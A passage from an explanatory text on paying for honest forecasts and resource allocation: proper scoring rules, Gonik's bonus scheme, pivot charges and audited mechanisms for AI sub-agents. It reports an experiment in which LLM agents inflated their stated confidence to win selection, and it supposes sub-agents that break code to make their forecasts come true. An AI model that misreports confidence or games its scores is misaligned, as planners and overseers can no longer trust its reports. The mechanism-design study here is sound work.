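| all five | 140 | 140 | 140 |

The trimmed mean still works with one exaggerator, and the median still works with two. When a majority exaggerates, the median is the worst of the three methods because the middle forecast comes from an exaggerator.

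When all five managers add 40, the planner receives 136, 138, 140, 142 and 144. It would receive the same numbers from five honest managers if the true figure were 140. Because the forecasts are identical, the planner can't tell these cases apart by averaging them or by checking how closely the managers agree. It needs information from outside the group, such as past sales or a record of how much these managers usually inflate their forecasts.

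A partly shared bias also limits what the planner gains by asking more people. Suppose all five managers know the true figure and inflate it as the northern manager did in the first example, by 15 on average with a standard deviation of 10. After the Bayesian correction, one report leaves a typical error of 9 units. Five reports reduce it to about 4 if the managers' inflation varies independently. If half the variance comes from something they share, such as a companywide bonus, five reports reduce the error only to 7, and a thousand would not get it much lower. A planner that wrongly treated the five reports as independent would be far too confident in its estimate.

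### The cost of doubting honest informants

Suppose the northern manager is honest, but the planner applies the correction for a manager who inflates. A truthful report of 140 becomes 120, and the shortage costs the firm €120. Over many months, the region is 12 units short on average, which costs about €72 a month. The shortage grows with demand, so the honest manager loses most when demand is exceptionally high. A truthful report of 160, for example, becomes 136, which leaves the region 24 units short.

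Taking an inflated report at face value also leads to large errors, so the best policy depends on how common honesty is. Believing an inflating manager gives a mean squared error of 325, compared with 80 after the correction. Correcting an honest manager's report gives an error of 160, compared with zero for believing it. If the planner has to treat all managers alike, it should believe them when more than about 60% are honest and correct their reports otherwise.

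The planner can do better by using each report to estimate the chance that the manager who sent it is honest. Suppose half the managers are honest and the rest inflate. A report of 140 then has only a 22% chance of coming from an honest manager. The planner's best estimate is about 124, which gives 22% weight to 140, the estimate if the manager is honest, and 78% to 120, the estimate if the manager inflates. A report of 90 has a 65% chance of coming from an honest manager, and the best estimate is about 87.

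People who suspect manipulation tend to discount information too much. In an experiment described in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers could base decisions on prices in a market where traders bet on future events. They relied too little on the prices when some traders were manipulating them. Suspicion of manipulation also led to worse decisions when there were no manipulators.

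A planner that is too sceptical can also create the misreporting it assumes. When a finance office routinely cuts budget requests, for example, honest department heads learn to pad them. Once an honest regional manager who needs 140 units starts reporting 165 to get them, the planner's records will show that the region inflates its reports, and the next correction based on those records will seem justified.

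## Paying for accurate forecasts

The northern region's manager inflates forecasts because a high figure brings more stock and carries no penalty. The planner can discount the figure, and the firm can also charge the manager for forecast errors. If the firm sets the charge well, the manager earns most by forecasting honestly, and the planner doesn't need to discount the forecast.

### Proper scoring rules

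In the 1950s meteorologists developed a way to reward probability forecasts. Say the planner asks the manager how likely the region is to sell more than 100 units next month. The manager reports a probability $y$. The outcome $x$ is 1 if the region sells more than 100 and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule $R(y,x)$ sets the manager's reward. The rule is a *proper scoring rule* if a forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ expects the highest reward from reporting $p$. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, call the rule strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward.

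The best-known example is the Brier score, here in a form where higher is better:

$$R(y,x)=1-(y-x)^2$$

The event happens with probability $p$, so the expected score is

$$1-p(1-y)^2-(1-p)y^2 \;=\; 1-p(1-p)-(y-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when $y=p$ and lowers the score otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper.

Squaring the distance between report and outcome matters because if the firm subtracted the unsquared distance, a manager who believed 70% would expect a score of $0.3+0.4y$ for reporting $y$, and so would report 100%.

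Paying by Brier score also gives the manager a reason to find out more. A manager who thinks the odds are even expects a score of 0.75, and one who knows the answer gets 1. If a full score pays €1,000, knowing the answer adds €250 to the expected payment, which may be enough to get the manager to ring some customers. But payment can't give the manager forecasting skill. In a study by Bloom and colleagues, prizes made business owners less optimistic but hardly more accurate.

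The proof assumes three things, one of which is that somebody eventually sees the outcome. The firm will see next month's sales, but it will never see the profit that a rejected project would have made.

Another is that the forecaster cares only about the expected score. Our manager also wants stock. Suppose each percentage point added to the report brings extra stock that the manager values at €2, and a full score is worth €1,000. The manager then does best by reporting ten points too high. The penalty is very small near the honest answer, so this exaggeration costs only €10 and brings in €20. Doubling the reward for accuracy would halve the exaggeration, but no finite reward would remove it.

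The last assumption is that the forecaster can't influence the outcome. A manager who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.79 for reporting it honestly, but could score a perfect 1 by reporting 0% and then stopping sales at the hundredth unit. Similarly, a sub-agent rewarded for predicting whether its code will pass the tests could predict failure and then break the code. Anyone who helps produce the result therefore needs a reward for the result as well as for the forecast.

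### Gonik's scheme

The bonus scheme that Gonik described in 1978, and IBM used in Brazil, combines the two. According to Chen, Gonik wanted to pay salespeople for what they sold and for effort even in poor territories, and to get fresh information about the market.

Each salesperson submits a forecast $F$. If sales $x$ match it exactly, the salesperson earns $\alpha F$. The firm deducts $u$ for each unit short of the forecast and adds $v$ for each unit above it:

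$$\text{pay}=\begin{cases}\alpha F-u(F-x) & \text{if } x\le F\\ \alpha F+v(x-F) & \text{if } x>F\end{cases}\qquad u>\alpha>v>0$$

With $\alpha$ at €10, $u$ at €14 and $v$ at €6, pay works out as follows.

| Forecast | Pay if sales are 80 | Pay if sales are 100 | Pay if sales are 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | €800 | €920 | €1,040 |
| 100 | €720 | €1,000 | €1,120 |
| 120 | €640 | €920 | €1,200 |

The accurate forecast pays most in every column. Selling more also pays more in every row, so the salesperson doesn't gain by throwing sales away to make a low forecast come true.

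Salespeople don't know their sales in advance, of course. Raising the forecast by one unit earns $\alpha-v$ more if sales turn out higher and costs $u-\alpha$ if they don't. A salesperson who maximises expected pay therefore raises the forecast until

$$P(X\le F)=\frac{\alpha-v}{u-v}$$

With these rates the right side is 4/8, or one half, so the salesperson reports the median, the figure that sales are equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The manager whose forecast doubled as a quota faced a trade-off of the same form, but the two rates were a side effect of that manager's pay plan, whereas the firm chooses them here.

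That lets the firm ask for the figure it needs. The planner in our example wants to produce the quantity that has a 60% chance of covering demand. If the firm lowers $v$ to €4, the right side becomes 6/10, and the planner can use the salesperson's forecast as the production order.

### The Soviet version

The Soviet Union introduced almost the same scheme for its enterprises in 1971. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) describes how it worked. Planners proposed a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it. The enterprise could then choose a higher or lower target, and its bonus rose or fell by a fixed rate per unit. Each unit produced above the chosen target earned at least 30% less than that rate, and each unit short of it cost at least 30% more. The tentative target only shifts the bonus by a fixed sum, so the formula for the enterprise's best choice is the same as for Gonik's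 salesperson.

Weitzman proposes setting the rates by a unit's value to the economy when it is promised, when it arrives unexpectedly, and when it fails to arrive. The same reasoning works for the manufacturer. Suppose it sells each unit for €20. A unit the salesperson forecast costs €10 to make and earns €10. An unexpected sale costs €16 because it needs the special run, so it earns €4. If a forecast sale falls through, the firm gets €6 for the unit instead of €20, a loss of €14. Rates of 10, 4 and 14 give exactly the 60% forecast that the planner wants.

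Only the proportions matter for the forecast, so the firm can pay a tenth of each amount. Weitzman says it has to pay the full amounts to get the right effort as well. The salesperson would then collect the firm's whole margin, and the firm would have to recover it through a much lower salary. Weitzman found no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates.

Jensen would avoid this by dropping the target and paying a constant rate per unit. Weitzman argues that such schemes suit situations where nobody needs to coordinate. A planner who has to order materials in advance needs a forecast, and a constant rate per unit gives a salesperson no reason to forecast carefully.

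### Would a choice of contracts work better?

A firm can also learn about a territory without asking for a number. It could offer each salesperson what economists call a menu of linear contracts, such as a choice between €1,000 plus €2 per unit sold and €400 plus €8 per unit sold. The two contracts pay the same at 100 units, so someone who expects to sell more takes the second and someone who expects to sell less takes the first. The planner learns from the choice whether the territory is a stronger or weaker market.

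Chen compared the best such menu with the best version of Gonik's scheme, for a market that is either good or poor. Over 81 numerical examples, Gonik's scheme earned the firm 4.27% less on average than the menu, and a single contract for everyone earned 3.97% less than Gonik's scheme. The menu earned 8.82% less than the firm could have made if it had seen both the market and the effort.

Gonik's scheme loses because it produces the same effort in both markets. Salespeople plan their effort and their forecast together, so one more expected sale raises the forecast by one unit and earns $\alpha$, however good the territory is. The menu can pay different rates. If $q$ is the probability of a good market and $d$ is how much more a good market sells without extra effort, Chen's formulas for the best commission rates, as shares of the firm's margin, are

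$$\text{good}=\frac{1}{1+r\sigma^2},\qquad \text{poor}=\frac{1}{1+r\sigma^2}\,\max\Big\{1-\frac{q}{1-q}\,d,\;0\Big\}$$

where $r$ measures the salesperson's dislike of risk and $\sigma$ the size of the random part of sales. The rate for the poor market is lower because of who else might take that contract. A salesperson in a good market who pretended it was poor would collect commission on $d$ sales that took no work. To prevent this, the firm has to make the other contract at least as generous, and a lower commission in the poor market makes that cheaper.

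In all 81 examples the two markets are equally likely and $d$ is at least 1, so the second formula gives a rate of zero, though smaller differences between the markets would give a positive rate. The winning menu in these examples therefore pays a flat salary in poor markets and gets no effort there. This departs greatly from Gonik's aim of rewarding hard work in difficult territories, and a firm that wants its salespeople to keep working there may prefer his scheme despite the lower profit.

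Chen also points out that Gonik's scheme stays simple as the firm grows. Each new territory needs one more number, a quota that adjusts for its size, whereas a menu needs two more numbers for every market condition the territory might face.

### When a higher forecast brings more stock

In Chen's model, the firm fills every order, using a special production run if necessary, so the forecast can't change how much the salesperson sells. But in many firms, a region can sell only what is in the warehouse. A salesperson there gains from a high forecast because it brings in more stock to sell, even under a rule that pays for accuracy.

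Scheele, Thonemann and Slikker (2018) studied this case in *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm*. A seller earns a bonus $b$ for each unit sold and pays a penalty for each unit of forecast error, $p_o$ if the forecast is too high and $p_u$ if it is too low. A producer reads the forecast and decides how much to make. In the laboratory version, each surplus unit costs the producer as much as each missing unit.

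Suppose the producer corrects for a constant exaggeration. One more unit in the forecast then adds one unit to production, which sells half the time and is worth $b/2$ to the seller. A seller who cares only about money raises the forecast until

$$P(X\le F)=\frac{b/2+p_u}{p_o+p_u}$$

Equal penalties always leave some exaggeration because the bonus still pushes the forecast up. The forecast is honest only when $p_o$ exceeds $p_u$ by exactly $b$.

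The researchers tested eight combinations on 64 students in Cologne, half of them sellers and half producers, with new anonymous partners each round. The seller saw a market figure that averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 30. A random change with the same standard deviation then raised or lowered demand. One group played the first four combinations and another group played the last four.

| Bonus per sale | Penalty per unit too high / too low | Exaggeration if sellers care only about money | Actual average exaggeration | Producer's average cost |
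|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 / 0 | no limit | 40.7 | 374 |
| 14 | 3 / 3 | no limit | 13.3 | 308 |
| 12 | 7 / 7 | 44.0 | 6.9 | 280 |
| 10 | 10 / 10 | 20.2 | 3.9 | 267 |
| 10 | 6 / 4 | 38.4 | 1.2 | 285 |
| 10 | 8 / 2 | 15.7 | −8.4 | 288 |
| 10 | 10 / 0 | 0 | −16.7 | 298 |
| 10 | 12 / 2 | 0 | −14.8 | 284 |

Without penalties, the forecasts hurt the producers more than they helped. A producer who ignored them and always made 100 would have had an average cost of about 339 over many rounds, compared with about 239 for one who knew the seller's market figure.

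Small penalties worked far better than the theory predicts, and the penalties that should have produced honest forecasts made people forecast much too low. The researchers explain this by revising the model. The sellers behaved as though a unit of penalty mattered about 3.6 times as much as a unit of bonus, and as though each unit of lying reduced their payoff by another 1.8. At those averages, with a bonus of 10, the two penalties need to differ by only about 2 to 4, instead of 10, to make honesty the best choice. The researchers then used these estimates to design new penalties, which produced nearly truthful forecasts from a new group of students.

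The University of Cologne's summary concludes that heavier penalties for forecasting too high work best. The table only partly supports this. Unequal penalties of 6 and 4 produced the most honest forecasts, but equal penalties of 10 produced the lowest cost. Sellers earned 734 on average under the unequal penalties and 621 under the equal ones, and a firm using equal penalties would have to make up the difference in salary. The comparison is also between two groups of students.

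An AI agent may not share people's dislike of penalties or lying, so the firm should test rates that suit a human manager before applying them to an agent.

Scheele (2017), a doctoral thesis with the same title, also reports a pilot at a large European pharmaceutical company. Product managers forecast three months ahead, and their forecasts for four example products were 16.2% too high on average. In one country, the company tied 6% of the managers' bonus to forecast accuracy. The bonus was 12% of salary, so for a manager earning €60,000 a year, about €430 depended on accuracy.

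During the pilot, forecast accuracy rose from 55.2% to 62.6% for consumer products and from 71.0% to 72.2% for prescription medicines. The share of forecasts that were too high fell from 68.6% to 55.4% for consumer products and from 58.0% to 52.6% for prescription medicines. The pilot had no comparison group, and the company was also explaining to its staff at the time why good forecasts mattered. One head of product management thought the money mattered less than having to discuss a missed objective with the boss.

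The company's accuracy measure may also have reduced the number of high forecasts without making managers more honest. A forecast's score was 100% minus its error as a percentage of actual sales, with a minimum of zero. If a manager thinks sales of 50 and 150 are equally likely, a forecast of 100 has an expected score of 33%, and a forecast of 50 has an expected score of 67%. Managers who understood the measure therefore had a reason to forecast low.

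### How salespeople get around the scheme

Gonik's formula assumes the salesperson cares only about average pay. Suppose a salesperson thinks sales of 80, 100 and 120 are equally likely. In the earlier pay table, a forecast of 100 earns €947 on average but only €720 in a bad month, while a forecast of 80 earns €920 on average and never less than €800. A salesperson with a mortgage might well give up €27 for that security, and the planner would get a forecast 20 units too low.

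Weitzman shows that dislike of risk always pushes the chosen target down in this way. This is hard to correct for because the planner doesn't know how much each person dislikes risk. Ekern (1979), in a comment on Weitzman's article, found that even how a person responds to a change in the rates depends on how their dislike of risk varies with income.

When the forecast is a probability, the firm can fix this by using the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize, instead of paying the score in money. A score of 0.79 gives a 79% chance. Because the only outcomes are winning and not winning, anyone who wants the prize does best by maximising their chance of winning, however cautious they are.

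Gonik's scheme also rewards salespeople for moving sales between months. If the northern region forecasts 100 units and could sell 110, the last ten earn €6 each. A salesperson who asks those customers to wait and includes their orders in next month's forecast earns €10 each. If the region is instead heading for 90 units, bringing ten orders forward from next month avoids a loss of €14 each and gives up €10 each later. Either move earns the salesperson an extra €40 and makes the forecast look accurate. To detect these moves, the planner could compare the date a customer asked for the goods with the date the sale closed.

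The penalty for falling short can also make targets more dependable. In Weitzman's model, an enterprise works harder when it is about to miss its own target, which helps everyone who planned around it.

The ratchet is harder to deal with. Under the Soviet formula, with a rate of €10, an enterprise that promises and delivers 120 instead of 100 earns €200 more that year. If the planners respond by raising the tentative target by 20 for the same basic bonus, the enterprise earns €200 less in every following year. Under the reform, targets and rates were fixed for five years at a time to prevent this, though Weitzman noted that the instructions allowed changes in extraordinary situations. In lecture slides, Grigoriadis blames the ratchet for the scheme's failure in practice. Slides are weak evidence, but the arithmetic makes the explanation plausible. An AI planner that recalculates every region's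 quota each month would bring the problem back.

### Letting employees bet

A firm can let many employees trade on a forecast instead of paying one manager for it. In an internal prediction market, a share might pay €1 if the northern region sells more than 100 units and nothing otherwise. An employee who thinks the chance is 70% expects to profit by buying at 60 cents, and the purchases push the price up. The planner reads the price as a probability. Hewlett-Packard, Google and Ford have run such markets.

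A market can draw on people the planner wouldn't think to ask, such as a warehouse clerk who has noticed a large customer's orders shrinking. It also pays people to correct one another. Suppose the manager wants more inventory and pushes the price up by buying 200 shares at an average of 65 cents when the true chance is 60%. The expected loss is only €10, which is cheap if it fills the warehouse. But colleagues who know better can profit by selling to the manager, which pushes the price back down. A small firm may have too few such colleagues to correct the price.

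Traders can also plant false information. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a 2017 case on PredictIt, a public betting site. An unknown polling firm published a survey in which the singer Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow. The price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing the day at 70. A political scientist who looked into it thought that moving the market was one motive, though probably less important than trolling the press. The polling firm denied it. Inside a company, a rumour about a cancelled order could move prices in the same way.

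More accurate prices don't guarantee better decisions either. Dianat and Siemroth (2020), in *Improving Decisions With Market Information*, compared two market designs in a laboratory. Managers made better decisions once they received advice, and they then did about equally well with both designs, even though the one that theory favours had more accurate prices.

### Why a prize for the best forecaster backfires

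Paying every forecaster by score is expensive and dull, so organisations often give one prize to the highest scorer. This undoes the incentive for honest reporting that a proper scoring rule creates, because forecasters now want to beat the others rather than score well on average.

Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which two forecasters compete for a prize that goes to the more accurate one. The first believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 20% likely. If the first reports 95% instead, they win whenever the event happens, which they think is 80% likely. The planner then receives a forecast of 95% from someone who believes 80%.

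Real competitors choose forecasts to improve their chances of winning. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results, built one model of the games and another of what rivals would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. A firm that ranks its sub-agents by past scores and sends all the work to the leader creates the same kind of contest, and a sub-agent just below a cut-off has the most to gain from a bold forecast.

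Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly best. Their solution is a lottery. With $n$ forecasters whose scores $R_i$ lie between 0 and 1, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(1+R_i-\text{average score of the others}\Big)$$

These probabilities add up to 1. No forecaster can affect the others' scores, so each does best by maximising their own expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report does this. In the example, the first forecaster believes that reporting honestly gives a 50.5% chance of winning and that reporting 95% gives a 49.4% chance.

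The drawback is that on a single event, the winner is close to random and the reward for honesty is tiny. With many events, the firm can run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize. But honesty remains the best strategy only if learning the outcome of one event wouldn't change anyone's forecast of another. Forecasts for regions that all depend on the same economy don't meet that condition.

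Sempere and Lawsen show that ranking forecasters by average Brier score also encourages them to avoid hard questions. Someone whose average squared error is 0.16 can expect to worsen it by forecasting any event with a chance between 20% and 80%, even if they know the chance exactly. Those are often the events a planner most needs help with. A ranking that adds up each forecaster's advantage over the crowd instead encourages them to answer every question, because copying the crowd's average on all of them beats leaving any blank.

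Any ranking of forecasters against each other also discourages them from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen suggest this is one reason most forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, come without an explanation. If a firm ranked its five regional managers, each might withhold what they knew about a customer who buys from all five. Paying each manager by their own score, on questions the planner assigns, removes the reward for avoiding hard questions and for withholding information from the others.

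## When the report decides who receives the resources

Proper scoring rules reward honest reports from a forecaster who cares only about the score. A sub-agent that states its confidence, or a division that estimates what its project will earn, usually also wants the planner to choose it. That makes scoring harder, because selection is all or nothing and a tiny exaggeration can win it.

### Just below the cutoff

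Suppose six contractors each send the planner an analysis and the probability that it is right. The planner uses the two analyses with the highest probabilities. Someone later checks all six, and the firm pays each contractor by Brier score, up to €1,000. A contractor whose analysis is used also gains €50 in future business.

One contractor believes its analysis has a 60% chance of being right, and the second-highest report among its rivals is 64%. The planner will pass it over if it reports 60%. Reporting 65% lowers its expected score payment by 1,000 × 0.05², or €2.50, but gains it €50.

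In general, if a full score pays $\eta$, an overstatement of size $d$ costs $\eta d^2$. When it wins a fixed benefit $b$, it pays whenever

$$b>\eta d^2$$

With these numbers, any contractor within 22 percentage points of the cutoff gains by reporting a number on the other side of it. Quadrupling the score payment to €4,000 narrows that range to 11 points, and narrowing it to one point would take €500,000 per contractor. Zhou and colleagues prove that no finite payment removes the incentive entirely, because the benefit of crossing the cutoff stays the same while the cost of a lie shrinks towards zero as the lie gets smaller.

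The first lie does the planner little harm, since an analysis with a 60% chance of being right is almost as good as one with a 64% chance. But the displaced contractor now has the same reason to report 66%, and the reports can rise well above what anyone believes.

### Cancelling the informant's stake

The firm could deduct €50 from any contractor whose analysis the planner uses. The contractor that reports 65% then gains €50 in business, loses €50 to the deduction and is €2.50 worse off than if it had been honest.

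Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, worked out the general rule. If the informant reports $r$, the planner responds with decision $\pi(r)$ and the outcome is $x$, the firm pays

$$C(r,x)=S(r,x)-b_{\pi(r),x}$$

where $S$ is a proper score and $b$ is what the decision is worth to the informant. The informant's own benefit cancels the deduction and leaves only the score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form.

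His example is a mayor who asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor only has to promise to reduce the forecaster's payment by whatever the final choice is worth to the forecaster, and doesn't have to reveal how high a chance of rain would move the ceremony indoors.

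The forecaster may prefer to say nothing, though, and hope that the mayor picks the hall anyway. To prevent this, a decision maker may have to pay the forecaster as much as the difference between what the best and worst decisions are worth to the forecaster. Boutilier therefore advises consulting experts who have little stake in the decision, whose interests are close to the decision maker's, or who can be required to answer, such as employees.

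The firm also has to know what the decision is worth to the informant. If it deducts €50 when selection is worth €60, selection still brings a net gain of €10, and contractors within 10 points of the cutoff gain by exaggerating. If selection is worth €40, contractors just above the cutoff gain by understating their confidence to avoid the deduction. Boutilier shows that misjudging this value does limited damage if the firm knows it fairly well, because the remaining lies change only close decisions. The firm can limit the damage further by making the score penalize reporting errors most heavily near the cutoffs that matter most. It can also choose at random between closely matched options, which removes the sudden jump in benefit at the cutoff but sometimes selects the worse option.

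### Charging for what the others lose

A firm that doesn't know what a grant is worth to each division can calculate each division's charge from the other divisions' reports. This is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule.

Suppose three divisions compete for one grant. Divisions A and B, from the earlier budget round, expect profits of €1.1 million and €1.3 million, and Division C expects €0.9 million. The planner gives the grant to the division with the highest report and makes it pay a *pivot charge* equal to the total loss its presence causes the others. If everyone is honest, B wins. Without B, the grant would have gone to A and earned €1.1 million, so B pays €1.1 million and keeps €0.2 million.

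If A instead reports €1.5 million, it wins, earns €1.1 million and pays €1.3 million. A loses €0.2 million, the same amount the firm loses by funding the wrong project. A's report can change whether A wins but not the price A would pay, so A gains nothing by overstating or understating the figure.

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied pay rules for a conglomerate whose head coordinates largely independent units. In the version with a pivot charge, the firm judges each division head on

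$$\text{own actual profit}+\text{others' reported profits}-\text{others' best without this division}$$

The division's report can't affect the last term. The first two add up to the firm's total profit as far as the division can tell, so it wants the planner to maximise that total.

*Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm* (Groves and Loeb, 1979) is about divisions that depend on one another and on funds from the same headquarters. Suppose the planner has three machines to share between A and B, whose profits in thousands of euros would be as follows.

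| Machines received | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 120 |

The best split gives A one machine and B two, for a total of 150. B could have made 120 with all three machines, so the firm credits A with 50 + 100 − 120 = 30. If A doubles all its figures, the planner gives it two machines. The total falls to 140, and A's credit falls to 80 + 60 − 120 = 20.

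Paying both heads a share of the firm's total profit seems simpler, and it works if both are honest, but it can fail if one exaggerates. If B triples its figures, the planner gives B all three machines and the true total drops to 120. Under profit sharing, A then does best by doubling its own figures, which restores the right split. With the Groves credit, A still does best by being honest, because the firm takes B's inflated figures at face value when it calculates A's credit.

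*The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* notes that honesty is a manager's best choice under the Groves scheme whatever the others do, but under profit sharing only if the others are honest too. If managers also dislike effort, honesty is generally no longer best under profit sharing even when the others are honest. It remains best under a modified Groves scheme whatever the others do, at least in a model without random events.

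Some firms may not need either scheme. *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* criticises much of the literature for using models in which managers have no reason to lie. If division heads don't care who gets the machines, the planner can ask them. Before introducing charges, a firm should therefore find out what its managers gain from extra resources, which might be a bonus or an easier year.

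### Where pivot charges fail

Divisions can avoid the charges by colluding. In the grant example, if A and C agree to report zero, B wins without paying anything and can share the €1.1 million it saves with them. The grant still goes to the right project. With more than one item to allocate, collusion can also change who wins. Suppose B needs two machines to earn €100,000, while A and C each need one to earn €30,000. If A and C both claim €100,000, each gets a machine. Neither pays anything, because the other divisions' reported profits would total €100,000 whether or not it took part. The firm earns €60,000 instead of €100,000.

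The firm also can't return the charges to the divisions however it likes. If it split B's €1.1 million between the two losers, A could raise its report to €1.29 million and collect an extra €95,000. Economists call this the problem of budget balance. Headquarters can keep the money, but the divisions then look less profitable than they are, which matters if their heads' bonuses depend on profit.

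A different error occurs when a head gains something from the grant besides divisional profit. Suppose A's head expects the project to bring a promotion worth as much to them as €0.3 million of that profit. The head reports €1.4 million, willingly pays the €1.3 million charge set by B's report, and wins the grant even though B's project is better. The charge leads each head to report what the grant is worth to them, which may not be what the project will earn.

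Repeated allocation gives divisions another way to gain from misreporting. Suppose the planner assigns computing time every day under an annual energy limit, and raises an internal price whenever recent use runs high. A division can understate its needs today to keep tomorrow's price low. Charging it for today's effect on the others doesn't remove this incentive. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025), in *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, add two safeguards. The planner keeps the internal price fixed for a stretch of rounds, so a division waits longer to benefit from a false report. It also makes some allocations at random, under rules that make a false report hurt the division immediately.

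The paper proves that nearly honest reporting is then an equilibrium in most rounds, if agents value future gains less than present ones. Fixing the price slows the planner's learning, but the planner can make up for this by using the honest reports to predict demand. The model assumes that the planner can't return the payments to the agents.

### Options that nobody tries

Because the firm never sees what a rejected project would have earned, an adviser can manipulate the score even without caring which project wins.

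Suppose an adviser believes that a new product has a 50% chance of success and a dull one has a 10% chance. The planner launches whichever gets the higher report and pays the adviser by Brier score. An honest adviser expects a score of 0.75, because an even chance is hard to forecast. If the adviser instead reports 5% for the new product and 10% for the dull one, the planner launches the dull one and the adviser expects 0.91. Because the new product is never launched, nobody will find out that the 5% was false.

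Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can make honesty about every option strictly best for the adviser if the planner always picks the most promising one. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes their partial solution, in which an adviser who gives the chosen product a probability $y$ is paid $2y-y^2$ if it succeeds and charged $y^2$ if it fails. This is the Brier score with one point taken off for failure. An honest adviser now expects 0.25 from the new product and 0.01 from the dull one, so wants the planner to launch the better product. The planner gets an honest probability for the product it launches, but the adviser can still give any lower probability for the other one.

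Taking a point off when a project fails gives the adviser a stake in its success. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that every rule that encourages both good recommendations and honest forecasts does this by giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. If the price rises with each share, the adviser buys until the next one costs more than the adviser thinks it is worth. The number of shares bought therefore reveals the project's expected value. The planner can't also reward accuracy about the project's risk, because the adviser would then favour projects with predictable results. If there are several advisers, none should be able to profit from a project's failure.

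A planner that needs honest forecasts for all the options can choose among them partly at random. Chen and Kash show that this works for a single adviser if every option has some chance of selection and the planner divides the score for the chosen option's forecast by that option's chance. Suppose the planner launches the more promising product 90% of the time and the other 10%. It multiplies the Brier score by 1/0.9 when it launches the more promising product and by 10 when it launches the other, so on average both forecasts count in full. An honest adviser expects a total score of 0.75 + 0.91 = 1.66, and one who gives the new product 5% expects 1.46.

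The planner has to carry out even the bad draws, because an adviser who expects someone to overrule them loses the reason to report honestly. In the grant example, funding A instead of B one time in ten would cost the firm an average of €20,000 per round. Doing it one time in a hundred would cost €2,000, but the firm would then have to multiply the rare score by 100.

Randomness alone doesn't prevent misreporting in a market where several traders update a shared forecast. In an example by Chen and Kash, the market's probabilities of 80% and 70% are already right, but the next trader gains by changing both to 75%. The trader's payment depends on both the previous forecast and the new one, and the new one also affects which option the planner will choose. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that a planner can sometimes avoid randomizing if informants report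 at the same time. Since none of them knows what the others will say, each is unsure which option the planner will choose.

Another solution is to make forecasters compete. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two or more forecasters play a zero-sum game, where one's gain is another's loss, and the planner takes the option with the best forecast from any of them. If one forecaster understates a good project's probability of success, a rival can gain by reporting it honestly, and the first one loses. The paper proves that the planner picks the best option in every equilibrium, though collusion between forecasters would undermine this.

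Random audits take fewer resources when the planner can check a rejected option without carrying it out. For example, it can have someone check a rejected analysis, but it can't do the same for a product that never went on sale. If it audits a random sample of all the analyses, chosen without regard to the reports, no informant can hide a false forecast by steering the decision.

### The audited pivot mechanism

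Zhou and colleagues combine Boutilier's deduction, the pivot charge and random audits in a mechanism for AI sub-agents. It has six steps:

1. Each agent submits its contribution before giving its confidence, so it can manipulate only the number.
2. The planner ranks the contributions by stated confidence and selects the top two. In the web-search experiments, first place has a value of 1 and second place 0.63.
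3. The planner deducts whatever benefit it has attached to being selected.
4. It charges each selected agent for what the others lose.
5. It audits a random sample of all contributions, including rejected ones, at a rate it fixed before seeing the reports.
6. For each audited contribution, it credits the agent with the value of its place if the contribution was good, adds a proper score, and divides both by the audit rate.

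An agent's payment is therefore

$$T=-G-p+\frac{z}{\varepsilon}\big[x\,y+\eta\,S(r,y)\big]$$

Here $G$ is the benefit of selection, $p$ is the pivot charge and $\varepsilon$ is the audit rate. The variable $z$ is 1 if the agent is audited and 0 otherwise. The agent's place is worth $x$, the outcome $y$ is 1 for a good contribution and 0 for a bad one, and $S$ is the Brier score for the report $r$. At an audit rate of 30%, an audited agent receives 3.3 times the usual credit, so its average payment is the same as if the planner checked everything.

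Suppose three agents believe their contributions have an 80%, 70% and 60% chance of being good. The third claims 71% and takes second place. It pays a pivot charge of 0.63 × 0.70 = 0.441 for displacing the second agent and expects a credit of only 0.63 × 0.60 = 0.378, a loss of 0.063. It also loses 0.012 in score. With only Boutilier's deduction and a score, it would lose just 0.012. The pivot charge matters most near the cutoff, because halving the gap between two agents halves the loss from the charge but cuts the loss in score to about a quarter.

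Both schemes make honesty the best strategy for an agent that maximises its expected payment. The mechanism needs the score because, with pivot charges alone, an agent can do equally well with different reports. In one of the researchers' cases, an agent whose true estimate was 16.5% could report anything from 1% to 36% without changing the selection or its payment.

### How AI agents responded

The experiment in which agents restated their initial confidence under different payoffs used 200 web-search queries and two agents for each of three models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In some conditions, the agent also had a calculator that listed the expected payoff of each possible report without marking the best one.

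| Payoff | Calculator | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (neutral repeat) | no | 0.185 | 0% |
| selection | no | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| selection and proper score | no | 0.225 | 51.6% |
| selection and proper score | yes | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| proper score, with the benefit of selection deducted | yes | 0.007 | 2.1% |
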